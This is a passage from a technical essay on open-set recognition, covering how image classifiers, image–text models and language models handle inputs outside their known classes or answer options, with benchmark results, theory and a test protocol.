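A developer can set the threshold using only images of known classes, provided that the classifier was not trained on them. Networks usually give training images higher scores than new ones, so a threshold based on training images would reject too many new images. With 1,000 held-out images, a threshold just above the 50th lowest score will reject about 5% of new images from known classes. Because the sample is limited, the true rate will usually be between 3.7% and 6.4%.

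The overall rate can hide large differences between classes, as with the handwritten 1s that some networks rejected because they resembled the training outliers.

### How many rejections are correct

Suppose 1% of inputs are unknown, and a rule rejects 95% of those and 5% of the known inputs. Out of 10,000 inputs, it rejects 95 of the 100 unknown ones and 495 of the 9,900 known ones. Only 95 of the 590 rejected inputs, or 16%, are unknown.

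The next table shows how this share changes with the proportion of unknown inputs. The last column is for a rule that rejects only 35% of unknowns, about the best that standard classifiers achieve on the hardest test described below. Both rules reject 5% of known inputs.

| Unknown share of inputs | Correct rejections, rule that catches 95% | Correct rejections, rule that catches 35% |
|---|---|---|
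| 0.1% | 1.9% | 0.7% |
| 1% | 16% | 6.6% |
| 10% | 68% | 44% |
| 50% | 95% | 88% |

Benchmarks often contain similar numbers of known and unknown images, as in the last row, so a rule can look much better on them than it would in use. If 1% of inputs are unknown and a rule rejects 95% of them, at least half of its rejections will be correct only if it rejects no more than 0.96% of known inputs. Rejecting fewer known inputs normally means accepting more unknown ones.

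### The ordinary classifier as a rival

Until 2022, most papers on open-set recognition compared a new method with a basic classifier and reported a large improvement. Vaze and colleagues asked how much of the improvement came from better training. They trained a small network on some of the classes in each of several standard image collections and used the remaining classes as unknowns. They tested three methods (a softmax threshold and two versions of the reciprocal-point method) on five divisions of the classes. The correlation between accuracy on known classes and AUROC was 0.95.

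That figure combines collections that vary widely in difficulty, from handwritten digits to small photographs of many kinds of object. Part of the correlation may arise because classes that are hard to tell apart make both tasks harder. Vaze and colleagues therefore compared networks on a single collection, ImageNet, whose standard version has 1,000 classes of photograph. They chose 1,000 "hard" unknown classes close to the known ones in a tree of word meanings, and 1,000 "easy" ones further away. The correlation was 0.88 for the hard classes and 0.63 for the easy ones. Among five networks of the same design but different depths, it was at least 0.99 for both.

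Vaze and colleagues found more direct evidence by improving the classifier. They trained the basic network for longer, varied the training images more and softened the training labels slightly. On one collection of small photographs, these changes raised the AUROC of the softmax threshold from the previously published 0.577 to 0.827, and switching to the maximum logit raised it to 0.830. Over six tests, AUROC rose by an average of 0.156, with about 0.14 of that due to better training. The improved classifier beat the best published results on four of the six. With similar training, the reciprocal-point method had almost the same average AUROC as the ordinary classifier.

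### Harder unknowns

A network trained on aeroplanes, cars, ships and trucks may reject a photograph of a bee because of its background or colours, without learning what makes a new class. Vaze and colleagues therefore assembled the Semantic Shift Benchmark, which combines the ImageNet test with collections of birds, cars and aircraft. For birds, the hard unknowns are species that share features such as bill shape with a known species.

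The next table compares their maximum-logit results with those of the strongest system that Bahavan and colleagues tested in 2026, using a softmax threshold:

| Collection | Accuracy, 2022 | AUROC, easy / hard, 2022 | Accuracy, 2026 | AUROC, easy / hard, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 86% | 0.88 / 0.79 | 77% | 0.82 / 0.73 |
| Cars | 97% | 0.94 / 0.82 | 93% | 0.91 / 0.82 |
| Aircraft | 92% | 0.91 / 0.82 | 86% | 0.85 / 0.78 |

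The 2026 networks started from different pretraining and were less accurate on known classes, so the table does not show that the methods have got worse. It also gives no sign that hard unknowns have become easy. In the 2026 system, the maximum logit score did better than the softmax score on the easy unknowns of all three collections and worse on the hard ones.

Lang, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues, in *From Coarse to Fine-Grained Open-Set Recognition*, studied this dependence with photographs of birds and insects. They sorted unknown species into seven levels by how closely they are related to a known one. The best type of score changed with the level, and scores based on logits or softmax did best for close relatives.

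Pretraining can make such tests unreliable if it includes the classes treated as unknown. In the ImageNet experiments of Vaze and colleagues, one type of network detected unknowns better than expected from its accuracy, but it had been pretrained on those classes. For birds, cars and aircraft, they instead used a network pretrained on photographs of places. Lang and colleagues avoided the problem by training from scratch on 2.7 million images.

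A test from September 2026 is even harder. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) looked for unknowns among ImageNet's own test images, some of which are mislabeled. They started with 2,597 images that earlier reviewers had not assigned to any of the 1,000 classes. At least two people examined each image, and the team kept the 655 for which they could agree on a specific class outside the list, such as the Denison barb, a fish originally labeled an electric ray.

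They tested an accurate recent classifier on these images and on 14 older sets of unknowns. For each set, the table gives the best of 21 rejection scores:

| Set of unknown images | Unknowns accepted at 95% recall | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Plants | 1.2% | 0.998 |
| NINCO, checked by hand | 16.9% | 0.967 |
| Semantic Shift Benchmark, hard ImageNet classes | 33.1% | 0.927 |
| IN1k-OOD | 48.2% | 0.833 |
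| Fi-ImageNet-1k | 65.0% | 0.842 |

AUROC is not enough to judge a rejection rule, because it averages over all thresholds, including many that nobody would use. The two sets in the last two rows have nearly the same AUROC, yet at the usual threshold the classifier accepts far more of the unknowns in one than in the other.

These figures are optimistic in one respect, because a developer would have to choose a score before seeing the test results. The third row is also suspect, because the classifier was first trained on the larger version of ImageNet that those unknown classes came from. On the other hand, Fi-ImageNet-1k consists of images that had already misled human labellers, so 65% is not a typical error rate for unknown photographs.

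### Errors that belong to the test

Some apparent errors are mistakes in the labels. Rozumnyi and colleagues found an object from an ImageNet class in 42% of 474 images that earlier reviewers had marked as belonging to none. If 10% of the "unknown" images in a test really show known classes, a perfect detector set to 95% recall will accept about 95% of those, giving it a false-positive rate of about 9.5%.

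*Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection* (2026) reports that many of the most confident false acceptances on ImageNet tests involve overlapping or nearly identical classes. One classifier called a cruise liner an ocean liner and a hot air balloon a balloon. Accepting such images may do no harm, so a developer should remove them or report them separately.

A more serious mistake is to use a training class as the unknown. Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, did this by accident in a test on scanned documents, and one detector's AUROC was 0.326, well below chance. The "unknown" documents were memos, which were in the training data, so the detector correctly scored them as familiar. When Balachandran retrained the network without memos, the AUROC rose to 0.911.

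### Where confident errors come from

A network learns the features that separate its known classes, and an unknown object may have those features too. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. The features of dogs overlapped almost entirely with those of cats, since fur and four legs are enough to tell a cat from a truck. A score based on distance in feature space had an AUROC of 0.537. Logit scores depend on the same features, and *CORE* (2026) describes any unknown that produces confident logits as invisible to these scores.

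Thomas Dietterich and Alex Guyer proposed the familiarity hypothesis as a general explanation. According to Lang and colleagues' summary, it holds that deep networks detect the absence of familiar features rather than the presence of new ones. A zebra would then score low if it lacked the features of known animals, but its stripes would not affect the score unless the network had learned to detect stripes for some known class. An unknown input with all the familiar features plus a new one would pass with high confidence.

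Inputs far from the training data can produce confident errors for a different reason. Most image networks use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which replace negative values with zero. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, prove that in almost every direction the confidence of such a network approaches 1 as the input moves away. The argument has three steps:

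1. The network divides the space of inputs into finitely many regions, and within each one the logits are linear functions of the input.
2. A straight line from the origin eventually enters a region that it never leaves.
3. From there on, the gap between the largest logit and the others grows in proportion to distance, unless two classes have identical slopes.

If there are two classes and the gap between their logits grows by 0.5 per unit of distance, the confidence is 0.73 at a distance of 2, 0.993 at 10 and 0.99995 at 20. Dividing all the logits by 10, a common way to make a network less confident, only means that the network reaches the same confidence at ten times the distance. Pixels have a limited range, so the theorem does not apply directly to images, but Hein and colleagues still constructed noise images that networks classified with high confidence. They propose training the network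 to be uncertain about noise and about the worst variations of it that the program can find.

Generative models estimate the probability density of the input itself, but this density can be an unreliable basis for rejecting unfamiliar inputs. Eric Nalisnick and colleagues showed in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018) that a model trained on photographs of animals and vehicles can give higher likelihoods to pictures of house numbers than to the kind of photographs it was trained on.

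This can happen even when the model is exactly right. Suppose known images have 100 independent features, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, while foreign images have the same means but a standard deviation of 0.5. The density is highest where every feature is 0, but known images almost never fall near that point. Foreign images fall closer to it, so the correct model typically gives them a density about 10¹⁶ times as high as it gives known images.

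### What known data cannot settle

Zhen Fang and colleagues proved in 2022 that better algorithms cannot remove all these errors. They call rejection learnable if some algorithm, trained only on known data, comes close to the lowest error its type of classifier can reach, whatever the unknowns are. No algorithm can do this if known and unknown inputs may overlap.

Suppose known images have a single feature, spread evenly between 0 and 1, and half of all future inputs are unknown. If the unknowns lie between 0.9 and 1, the best rule rejects everything above 0.9 and misclassifies 5% of inputs, whereas accepting that range would misclassify 50%. If the unknowns lie above 2, the best rule accepts everything up to 1 and makes no errors. The training data are the same in both cases, so an algorithm has no basis for choosing between the two rules.

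Even without overlap, learning is impossible for many limited types of classifier. Fang and colleagues also found conditions that make it possible. For example, a finite number of possible inputs, no overlap, and a classifier flexible enough to represent almost any rule are together sufficient. The theorems rule out success against all kinds of unknowns at once, but a developer who knows something about the likely unknowns may still do well.

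Li and colleagues make a broader objection. The useful quantity is the probability that an input comes from outside the known classes, which depends on the ratio

density of the input among unknowns ÷ density of the input among knowns

A distance score measures how unusual the features are, and a softmax score measures uncertainty about which known class is correct. Neither estimates the numerator of the ratio, the likelihood under "something else", which Barnard said nobody could supply.

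Suppose known inputs have a normal distribution with mean 0 and unknown ones a normal distribution with mean 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. Rejecting inputs with low density under the correct model of the known data gives an AUROC of 0.855. Rejecting large values instead gives 0.921, because the larger an input is, the more likely it is to be unknown, but the known data alone can't be used to determine which side to reject.

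In tests on 14 image networks, Li and colleagues found that rejection rules based on logit scores accepted over 60% of unknown images on average when the threshold was set to accept 95% of known ones. They also trained a linear classifier on the features of both known and unknown images to estimate the best result that any score based on those features could reach. Much of the gap between this classifier and an ordinary distance score came from irrelevant features, and the features that helped detect one set of unknowns made the score worse on others.

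Adding an "unknown" class helps only if its examples resemble the unknowns that arrive later. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as examples of "unknown". It could then reject bottles and cans, but not hamsters and mice.

The best reply comes from the results of Vaze and colleagues, which show that a score that measures the wrong quantity can still rank inputs usefully, and that the ranking improves as classifiers do. Li and colleagues accept that training on more varied data generally helps, but on one difficult set even their largest network had an error of over 5% that they call irreducible. That figure assumes a linear detector, so a more flexible one might do better with the same features. Balachandran thinks the mislabelled memos complement their argument, because that failure came from the test and disappeared once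 the test was corrected.

The objection is strongest against claims that a score detects unknowns in general, and weaker against a rule that a developer has tested on the unknowns that matter for a particular use.

### A test protocol

The results above suggest the following procedure:

1. Estimate what share of inputs will be unknown, and decide how many wrong rejections and wrong acceptances are tolerable.
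2. Collect unknowns at several levels of similarity, including the closest lookalikes and, if possible, inputs from actual use. *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (2026) found that the best detector changes from one subject area to another, so published rankings are a poor substitute.
3. Check that none of the unknown classes appeared in training or pretraining. Have people inspect the images for known objects. An AUROC well below 0.5 is a reason to look for a labelling mistake.
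4. If the method needs examples of unknowns for tuning, take them from other classes than the test. Bahavan and colleagues, for instance, tuned their bird classifier on images from other collections.
5. Set the threshold on held-out known images and leave it fixed.
6. Report accuracy, the share of each known class that the rule rejects, and the share of unknowns it accepts at each level of similarity. Compare the results with those of a well-trained ordinary classifier that uses the maximum softmax and the maximum logit.
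7. Recalculate the share of correct rejections for the expected proportion of unknowns.
8. Sort the accepted unknowns by confidence and examine the top ones. Report the acceptance rate among high-confidence unknowns separately, because it can be much higher than the overall rate.

The number of unknown images limits the precision of the result. Rozumnyi and colleagues calculate that with 655 images the margin of error is at most 3.9 percentage points. If a rule accepts none of 300 unknown images, its true error rate could still be 1%. The uncertainty is greater when the images come from only a few classes, because errors tend to affect whole classes.

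### Face recognition with a watch-list

At an airport that compares passengers with a watch-list, almost everyone is unknown. Suppose the list has 1,000 people, and the system wrongly matches two different people once in 100,000 comparisons. Each passenger is compared with everyone on the list, so someone who isn't on it sets off an alarm about 1% of the time, even though the same error rate would be excellent for checking one traveller against one passport. With 100,000 passengers a day, that makes about 1,000 false alarms a day. If ten people on the list pass through that day and the system identifies nine, fewer than one alarm in 100 is correct.

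*Toward Open-Set Face Recognition* (Günther, Cruz and colleagues, 2017) introduced a test for this situation. It divided the people in a public collection of photographs into three groups. The system had to recognise 602 listed people. Another 1,070 appeared in the training data only as people to ignore, like airport staff who pass the camera every day. The remaining 4,096 appeared only in the test, like ordinary passengers. The main measure was the share of listed people that the system identified at a fixed rate of false alarms, so the test sets the threshold from the scores of strangers instead of known people.

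Günther and colleagues compared three methods using the same facial features. A threshold on similarity worked well when everyone in the test was on the list, but not when strangers appeared. Linear discriminant analysis, which reweights the features to separate the people in the training data, was very good at ignoring the "staff" but not the "passengers". The third method fits a Weibull distribution to the distances between each listed person's images and the most similar images of other people, and it handled both groups about equally well. A test with only the "staff" as strangers would not have revealed the second method's failure.

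## Whether models with open vocabularies know when nothing fits

The classifiers in the previous section can name only the classes in their training data. Image–text models such as CLIP learn from captioned images and have no fixed list of classes, so users can ask about any class they can put into words. Language models can likewise attempt questions on almost any subject. But if a user supplies a list of options that omits the right one, both kinds of model have the same problem as a classifier with fixed classes.

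### How an open vocabulary becomes a closed list

CLIP converts an image and a list of prompts, such as "a photo of a dog", into vectors. It calculates the similarity between the image and each prompt, multiplies each similarity by about 100 and applies softmax. Suppose the image shows a zebra, and the prompts for dog, car and chair have similarities of 0.22, 0.19 and 0.18. CLIP's confidence in "dog" is then 0.94. If the user adds a prompt for zebra with a similarity of 0.27, the confidence in "dog" falls to 0.007. CLIP could already recognise the zebra, but with the original prompts it could only rank dog, car or chair first.

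In *Open-Set Recognition in the Age of Vision-Language Models*, Miller, Sünderhauf and colleagues (2024) define an unknown class as one missing from the user's list, even if it appeared in the training data. They ran six image–text classifiers on 50,000 ImageNet photographs, first with all 1,000 labels and then with each photograph's correct label removed, so that every answer in the second run was an error. With a threshold that kept 95% of the correct answers from the first run, between 53% and 69% of these errors still passed, depending on the model, even when using each model's best confidence score. The test is hard because ImageNet has more than 100 breeds of dog, so removing one leaves many that look similar.

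Listing every noun in the dictionary does not help. When Miller and colleagues added more and more labels, the classifiers became worse both at naming listed objects and at rejecting unlisted ones. They also tried adding random strings such as "braxl", or random vectors, and rejecting any image that matched one of these best:

| Classifier and additions | Photographs without a correct label that still got a listed one | Accuracy with the correct label listed |
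|---|---|---|
| CLIP, none | 100% | 62% |
| CLIP, 2,500 random words | 70% | 57% |
| ImageBind, none | 100% | 77% |
| ImageBind, 2,500 random words | 46% | 68% |
| SigLIP, none | 100% | 76% |
| SigLIP, 2,500 random words | 52% | 69% |
| SigLIP, 2,500 random vectors | 5% | 21% |

ImageBind avoided more than half of the errors but lost 11% of its correct answers. In some models, the random words mostly caught low-confidence errors that a confidence threshold would have caught anyway.

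Open-vocabulary detectors, which also locate objects within an image, did worse. Miller and colleagues gave seven of them lists that omitted every labelled object in the image, and the detectors still reported between 20 and 300 objects per image. At a threshold that kept 95% of correct detections, at best about one detection in five was correct. Most of these detectors already had a "background" entry meant to absorb unlisted objects. Adding 100 random words to OV-DETR's list removed 84% of its errors and 15% of its correct detections. Adding 100 random vectors to Detic's list removed all of its errors but also 97% of its correct detections.

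### Removing the right answer from a multiple-choice question

For language models, the equivalent test is a multiple-choice question without a correct option. An early study, *LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option* (2024), replaced the correct option with "none of the above". Apart from GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, no model chose it more than 48.5% of the time.

Tam, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *None of the Above, Less of the Right*, repeated the test with 28 models on MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects. Scores fell by 30% to 50% when "none of the above" replaced the correct option, but barely changed when it replaced a wrong one. DeepSeek-V3 dropped from 90.8% to 65.7% when the correct option was replaced. The drop was smallest in mathematics, probably because a model can work out the answer first and then check whether it is listed. In business ethics,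 it has to evaluate each option.

*None of the Others* (Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco, 2025) reports an average loss of 57% on the same collection and interprets this as evidence that models rely on memorised answers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 86% to 40% and o3-mini from 89% to 65%. GPT-3.5 Turbo fell to 9%, well below the 25% expected from guessing. A score that low suggests that the model avoids the phrase itself, which is seldom the right answer in real exams, so memorisation may not explain the whole drop.

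Newer models do better, at least in mathematics. Kim and Jung (2026), in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, deleted the right answer from 1,118 mathematics questions with ten options and told the models to abstain if no option was correct:

| Model | Accuracy with the right option present | Wrong option chosen after its removal |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 95% | 31% |
| GPT-5-mini | 98% | 14% |
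| GPT-5 | 98% | 12% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 97% | 21% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 96% | 10% |

Few of these errors occur because the model doesn't know the answer. On questions that GPT-5 had answered correctly in three runs, it still chose a wrong option 10% of the time when the correct one was removed. GPT-5 was released in August 2025 and was tested at a low reasoning setting, so this result may not reflect what the strongest current models can do.

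Outside mathematics, models still often choose an answer when none is correct. On 340 questions from many subjects, GPT-5-mini chose a wrong option 46% of the time. In *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated*, Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) gave models several questions at once with a shared list of answers, deleted some of the correct answers and allowed "none" as a reply. Gemini 3.8 Flash, the best model in the test, still chose an answer for 17% of the unanswerable questions about long texts, 38% of those in graduate-level science and 54% of those about medical images. Nine open-weight vision models did so for at least 96% of the unanswerable medical questions. All the models ran with extended reasoning off or at its lowest setting.

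Some recent products return probabilities instead of text. Munot (2026), in *When Multiple Choices Are Correct*, tested three of these "decision models", including OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna Decisions, on lists with no correct choice. The probabilities had to add up to 1 even then, and the average confidence in the top choice ranged from 0.49 to 0.87. When "none of the above" was added as a choice, the models selected it for 93% to 100% of lists of random, unrelated choices. But when the question was which articles of the European Convention on Human Rights a state had violated, and none of the listed articles was correct, they selected "none of the above" only 7% to 37% of the time. Near misses like these are also difficult for image classifiers.

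### Questions with missing information

A question can also be unanswerable because of what it leaves out. For example, someone may ask how much of a drug to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram without giving the dog's weight. For *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) collected over 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 data sets. Some lack essential details, while others rest on a false premise or have no known answer. The team made new ones by deleting everything before the final question in mathematics and science problems.

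Kirichenko and colleagues tested 20 models and found that size made almost no difference to how often a model abstained when it should. They also compared two reasoning models with the ordinary versions they came from. Training for step-by-step reasoning made abstention worse by 24% on average, and the reasoning versions often invented details that were missing from the question. Allowing more reasoning raised accuracy on answerable questions, but abstention stayed level or fell.

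Tests in 2026 on newer models show the same pattern. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) compared pairs of models from six families and again found that the reasoning versions were worse at abstaining relative to how well they answered. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) gave six leading vision–language models instructions for a robot. They abstained in 41.3% of cases when the object was missing from the scene, but in only 2.6% when the instruction could refer to several objects. Raising GPT 5.4's reasoning level made it abstain less.

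This can be consistent with the progress in mathematics. When the right option is missing, a model that reasons carefully gets an answer that matches none of those listed. A question that omits a fact produces no such mismatch, and further reasoning may only lead the model to assume a plausible value.

### Why guessing pays

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) blame hallucinations on the way developers train and grade models. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave a different wrong date in each of three attempts.

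Part of the explanation lies in the first stage of training, when a model learns to imitate text. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, the theory predicts that the model will be wrong about at least 20% of birthdays. The argument is related to a 1953 result by I. J. Good, which uses the share of observations seen only once to estimate the probability that the next one will be new.

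Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know", but most tests give that reply the same score as a wrong answer. Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 of 100 four-option questions. The first leaves the remaining 40 blank and scores 60. The second guesses, gets 10 of them right and scores 70. If the test deducted a point for each of its 30 errors, the second model would score 40, while the first would still score 60. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists MMLU-Pro, GPQA, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam among the prominent tests that give no credit for expressing uncertainty. Kalai and colleagues want developers to change the scoring of these main tests, because a few extra hallucination tests would not outweigh them.

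Some evidence supports this account. Kirichenko and colleagues examined a model at successive stages of training and found that it became worse at abstaining after the stage that rewarded only verifiably correct answers.

Telling an already trained model about a penalty for errors has much less effect. Kim and Jung offered 4 points for a correct answer and varied the penalty for an error between 0.5 and 2 points, which changed almost nothing. However, the test covers a narrow range, because a model should abstain only when its probability of being right is below 0.11 at the smallest penalty and 0.33 at the largest. The wording of the instruction mattered more. On questions it could reliably solve, Gemini 3.0 Flash chose a wrong option 32% of the time when told to abstain if unsure, and 9% when told to abstain if no option was correct.

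### What each remedy costs

An explicit "none" option is the simplest remedy. Eltahir and colleagues measured its cost on the questions about long texts, comparing the shared list, where only the instructions mention "none", with separate questions that print "none of these" as an option:

| Model | Unanswerable questions answered: shared list | Unanswerable questions answered: printed option | Answerable questions refused: shared list | Answerable questions refused: printed option |
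|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 17% | 10% | 20% | 18% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 28% | 12% | 14% | 27% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88% | 44% | 3% | 13% |
| Qwen3-32B | 99% | 52% | 0% | 11% |

Gemini 3.8 Flash refused 18% of the questions that had a right option, but it gets 95.5% of such questions right when it has to pick an answer, so it could have answered most of the ones it refused. If 5% of a user's questions had no right option, only about one in five of its refusals would be correct. Kim and Jung's results do not measure mistaken refusals, because their models could abstain only on questions that had no right answer.

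For open-ended questions, the nearest equivalent is a system prompt that describes when to abstain. Kirichenko and colleagues found that such a prompt increased correct abstentions without significantly raising the share of abstentions that were mistaken, but they doubt that it improves models' underlying reasoning about uncertainty.

Developers can also train models to abstain. Tam and colleagues trained a small Llama model on questions with a "none" option. Its accuracy rose from 29% to 58% when "none" was the right answer, but fell from 64% to 55% when another option was right.

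Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, use a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an error and a value c in between for abstaining. As in Chow's rule, the model should then answer only when its probability of being right exceeds c. In practice, standard training can produce a model that always abstains. Once nearly all its attempts are abstentions, the training signal shrinks towards zero and it cannot recover. The new method instead maximises

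(1 − c) × log(probability of success) + c × log(1 − probability of error)

The first term falls without limit as success becomes rare, so training continues to favor solving problems. On problems from AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, a 4-billion-parameter model's error rate fell from 79.1% to 8.9%, while its success rate fell by 3.1 percentage points. Its initial success rate was at most 20.9%, so it lost at least about 15% of its correct answers. The most cautious setting also improved abstention on AbstentionBench, although the training used only mathematics.

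A third approach is to reject answers whose confidence score falls below a threshold. As with image classifiers, the developer can fix the share of wrong refusals in advance, but the benefit depends on how well the score separates right answers from wrong ones. Hedged wording separates them poorly. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones, so rejecting every hedged answer would discard about one correct answer in nine and still let through about three-quarters of the errors. For comparison with their own method, Arora and colleagues trained a model to state a numerical confidence and applied a threshold to it. Their method gave more correct answers at a lower error rate.

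A separate detector could use signals that do not appear in the answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models internally distinguish solvable from unsolvable problems but often fail to abstain. When Kirichenko and colleagues had a second model read the written reasoning as well as the final answer, it found more expressions of uncertainty but also flagged more answerable questions. The reasoning often includes doubts even when the model goes on to solve the problem, so a detector that reads it needs its own threshold, set on answerable questions.

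## New objects of a known type and new kinds of thing

A correct answer of "none of the above" does not identify the missing thing. How much the model can help identify it depends on whether it is an unknown instance or an unknown kind. An unknown instance is an unlisted object of a type the model already describes, such as another aircraft in a radar model. An unknown kind is a type, property or cause that the model cannot describe, such as birds in the same model.

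Astronomers faced both problems in the nineteenth century. Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit, and in 1846 Urbain Le Verrier calculated where an unseen planet would have to be to explain this. Observers in Berlin found Neptune within one degree of that position. *Unifying Logic and Probability* uses Neptune as an example of inferring that an object exists without observing it directly. An open-universe program could in principle have made the same inference, but only if its programmer had declared the type "planet", included Newton's law of gravity and left the number of planets open.

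Mercury's orbit also disagreed with the predictions of Newton's theory. Its closest point to the Sun moves about 43 arcseconds per century more than the theory predicts. In 1859 Le Verrier proposed another unseen planet, Vulcan. Astronomers searched for it for decades, but it does not exist. The error was in Newton's law, and Einstein's general theory of relativity accounted for the discrepancy in 1915.

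Suppose a program contains Newton's law and gives Vulcan a prior probability of 0.01. If the discrepancy in Mercury's orbit is a million times as probable with Vulcan as it would be from measurement error alone, the posterior probability of Vulcan is 0.9999. Six failed searches, each with a 90% chance of finding the planet if it exists, would lower it to 0.01. The program would then attribute the discrepancy to measurement error, even though it had assigned such an error an extremely low probability. It could never conclude that the law was wrong, because the law holds in every possible world the program can represent.

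### Why more data does not add a kind

New evidence can change the probabilities of a BLOG program's possible worlds, but it cannot add a type that the author did not declare. If a radar program declares no bird type, none of its possible worlds contains a bird, and a user cannot write a query about one.

A Dirichlet process can always create another cluster, but its base distribution limits the form that cluster can take. Suppose a biologist uses one to sort birds by wing length and weight. A new species can appear as a new cluster, so in this sense the model discovers kinds. If the base distribution covers only the means and variances of normal distributions, though, every species the model can represent is a bell-shaped group in the same two measurements. Two species that differ only in their song will share a cluster however many birds the biologist measures.

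The "unknown" output of an open-set classifier has the opposite weakness, because it can apply to almost any input but does not describe the input. A zebra, a forklift and a mushroom all receive the same label, which does not indicate whether they belong to the same class.

King (2026) argues in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* that a system that can change only numerical parameters can discover only hypotheses that are settings of those parameters. To discover others, it has to be able to add new entities, relations or mechanisms to the language in which it expresses hypotheses.

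### Where an unknown kind goes

The model still has to explain the data that an unknown kind produces, and it uses whatever parts it has:

| Model | Unknown kind | Where the data go | Possible sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radar tracker | a flock of birds | false alarms, or slow aircraft | false alarms concentrated in one place |
| Measurements with normal errors | a cause that sometimes shifts the readings | a larger error variance | errors that form two groups |
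| Mixture of normal distributions | a group with a different shape | extra components | components that overlap or form a pattern |
| Ordinary classifier | a new class | the most similar known class | a class with unusually varied members |
| Open-set classifier | several new classes | one "unknown" label | rejected inputs that form groups |

This can also distort the model's conclusions about things it does describe. Suppose a sensor's errors have a standard deviation of 1, and an unmodelled cause raises 10% of its readings by 4. A model with a single normal error distribution will estimate an average that is 0.4 too high and a standard deviation of 1.56. It will then treat all the readings as less precise than they are, including the 90% that the cause did not affect.

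In the same way, a flock of birds can raise a radar program's estimate of the density of false alarms. If the program uses one density for the whole area, it becomes less confident in matching blips to aircraft, even far from the flock. King argues that a large, structured discrepancy should prompt a search for explanations, and warns against rejecting the data or simply widening the error bars, which a model with an adjustable noise term does automatically.

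### Points on a ring

Suppose the data are points scattered around a circle of radius 10, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in their distance from its centre. The best-fitting single normal component has its mean at the centre of the circle, where there are no points. It predicts that 22% of new points will fall within 5 units of the centre, although almost none will.

A mixture with an unlimited number of normal components fits the ring much better by covering it with narrow ellipses. Each extra component adds six parameters: two for its centre, three for its spread and direction, and one for its weight. A rough calculation with the Bayesian information criterion, used earlier for the Laplace data, gives a best number of about six components for 100 points, eleven for 1,000 and sixteen for 10,000. With six components, each ellipse has a standard deviation of about 3 along the ring and 0.6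 across it.

An analyst would receive a list of six groups of similar size, and most points would belong clearly to one of them. The model would also predict new points fairly well, but its output would not identify the ring. If the data had only two dimensions, a plot would show the ring immediately, but an analyst with 50 measurements per point might never plot the right two.

Two other clues suggest that the groups are artificial, though neither suggests a ring. The number of components rises with the sample size, as it does whenever the assumed shapes are wrong. And if the analyst refits the model from different starting points, the ellipses may end up in different places, because rotating all six around the ring hardly changes the fit. Ellipses fitted to well-separated groups would stay in the same places.

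If the analyst adds a ring-shaped component, it needs only four parameters: two for the centre, one for the radius and one for the width. With 100 points, the same approximation gives odds of more than 10⁴⁰ to 1 for one ring over six ellipses. This evidence was already in the data, but the program could not use it until someone specified the ring as a hypothesis.

### Could a rich enough language contain every kind?

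One reply is that the modeller should have chosen a richer language. Goodman, Gerstenberg and Tenenbaum, in *Probabilistic programs as a unifying language of thought*, note that many families of models cannot express one another. For example, grammars cannot be written as graphical models, nor nonparametric models as logical ones. The number of separate families worries them, so they adopt probabilistic programs as a common language.

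In the 1960s, Ray Solomonoff extended the idea to every program that a general-purpose computer can run. His universal prior gives a program of L bits a weight of about 2⁻ᴸ, so every process that a computer can simulate has a prior probability above zero, including rings, flocks of birds and relativistic orbits. If a 500-bit program describes the true process, predictions from the universal prior have a total log loss at most about 500 bits higher than that program's, however long the data continue.

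This answers the objection about which hypotheses the prior contains, but it does not provide a usable method, because no algorithm can compute the universal posterior exactly. One reason is that no algorithm can decide for every program whether it will ever finish. Practical systems have to work around this. *Stochastic Summaries* (2026), which searches for probabilistic programs that describe a data set, penalises each candidate in proportion to its probability of running forever. It also narrows the search by starting from a sketch, a partly written program whose recursive functions have blank bodies for the search to fill.

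The time needed to search is an equally serious problem. There are about 10³⁰ programs of 100 bits, and testing a billion per second would take 40 trillion years. A practical search must therefore try some programs long before others, and the order depends on the language, so the choice of vocabulary still decides which kinds of thing a program can find in practice. Suppose a ring takes 50 bits to describe in a language that has circles and 500 bits in one that lacks them. The second language makes the ring's prior probability 2⁴⁵⁰ times lower. Enough data would overcome that penalty in theory, but a search that starts with short programs would never reach the ring.

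### Inventing predicates

Inductive logic programming searches for logical rules that explain a set of examples. The user supplies predicates, which are symbols for properties and relations, and some systems can invent more. Cropper and Morel (2021) illustrate this in *Predicate Invention by Learning From Failures* with the relation "grandparent". Given only "mother" and "father", a program needs four rules, one for each combination such as a mother's father. If it invents a predicate that holds for both mothers and fathers, which people would recognise as "parent", it needs only three rules, with 7 terms in total instead of 12.

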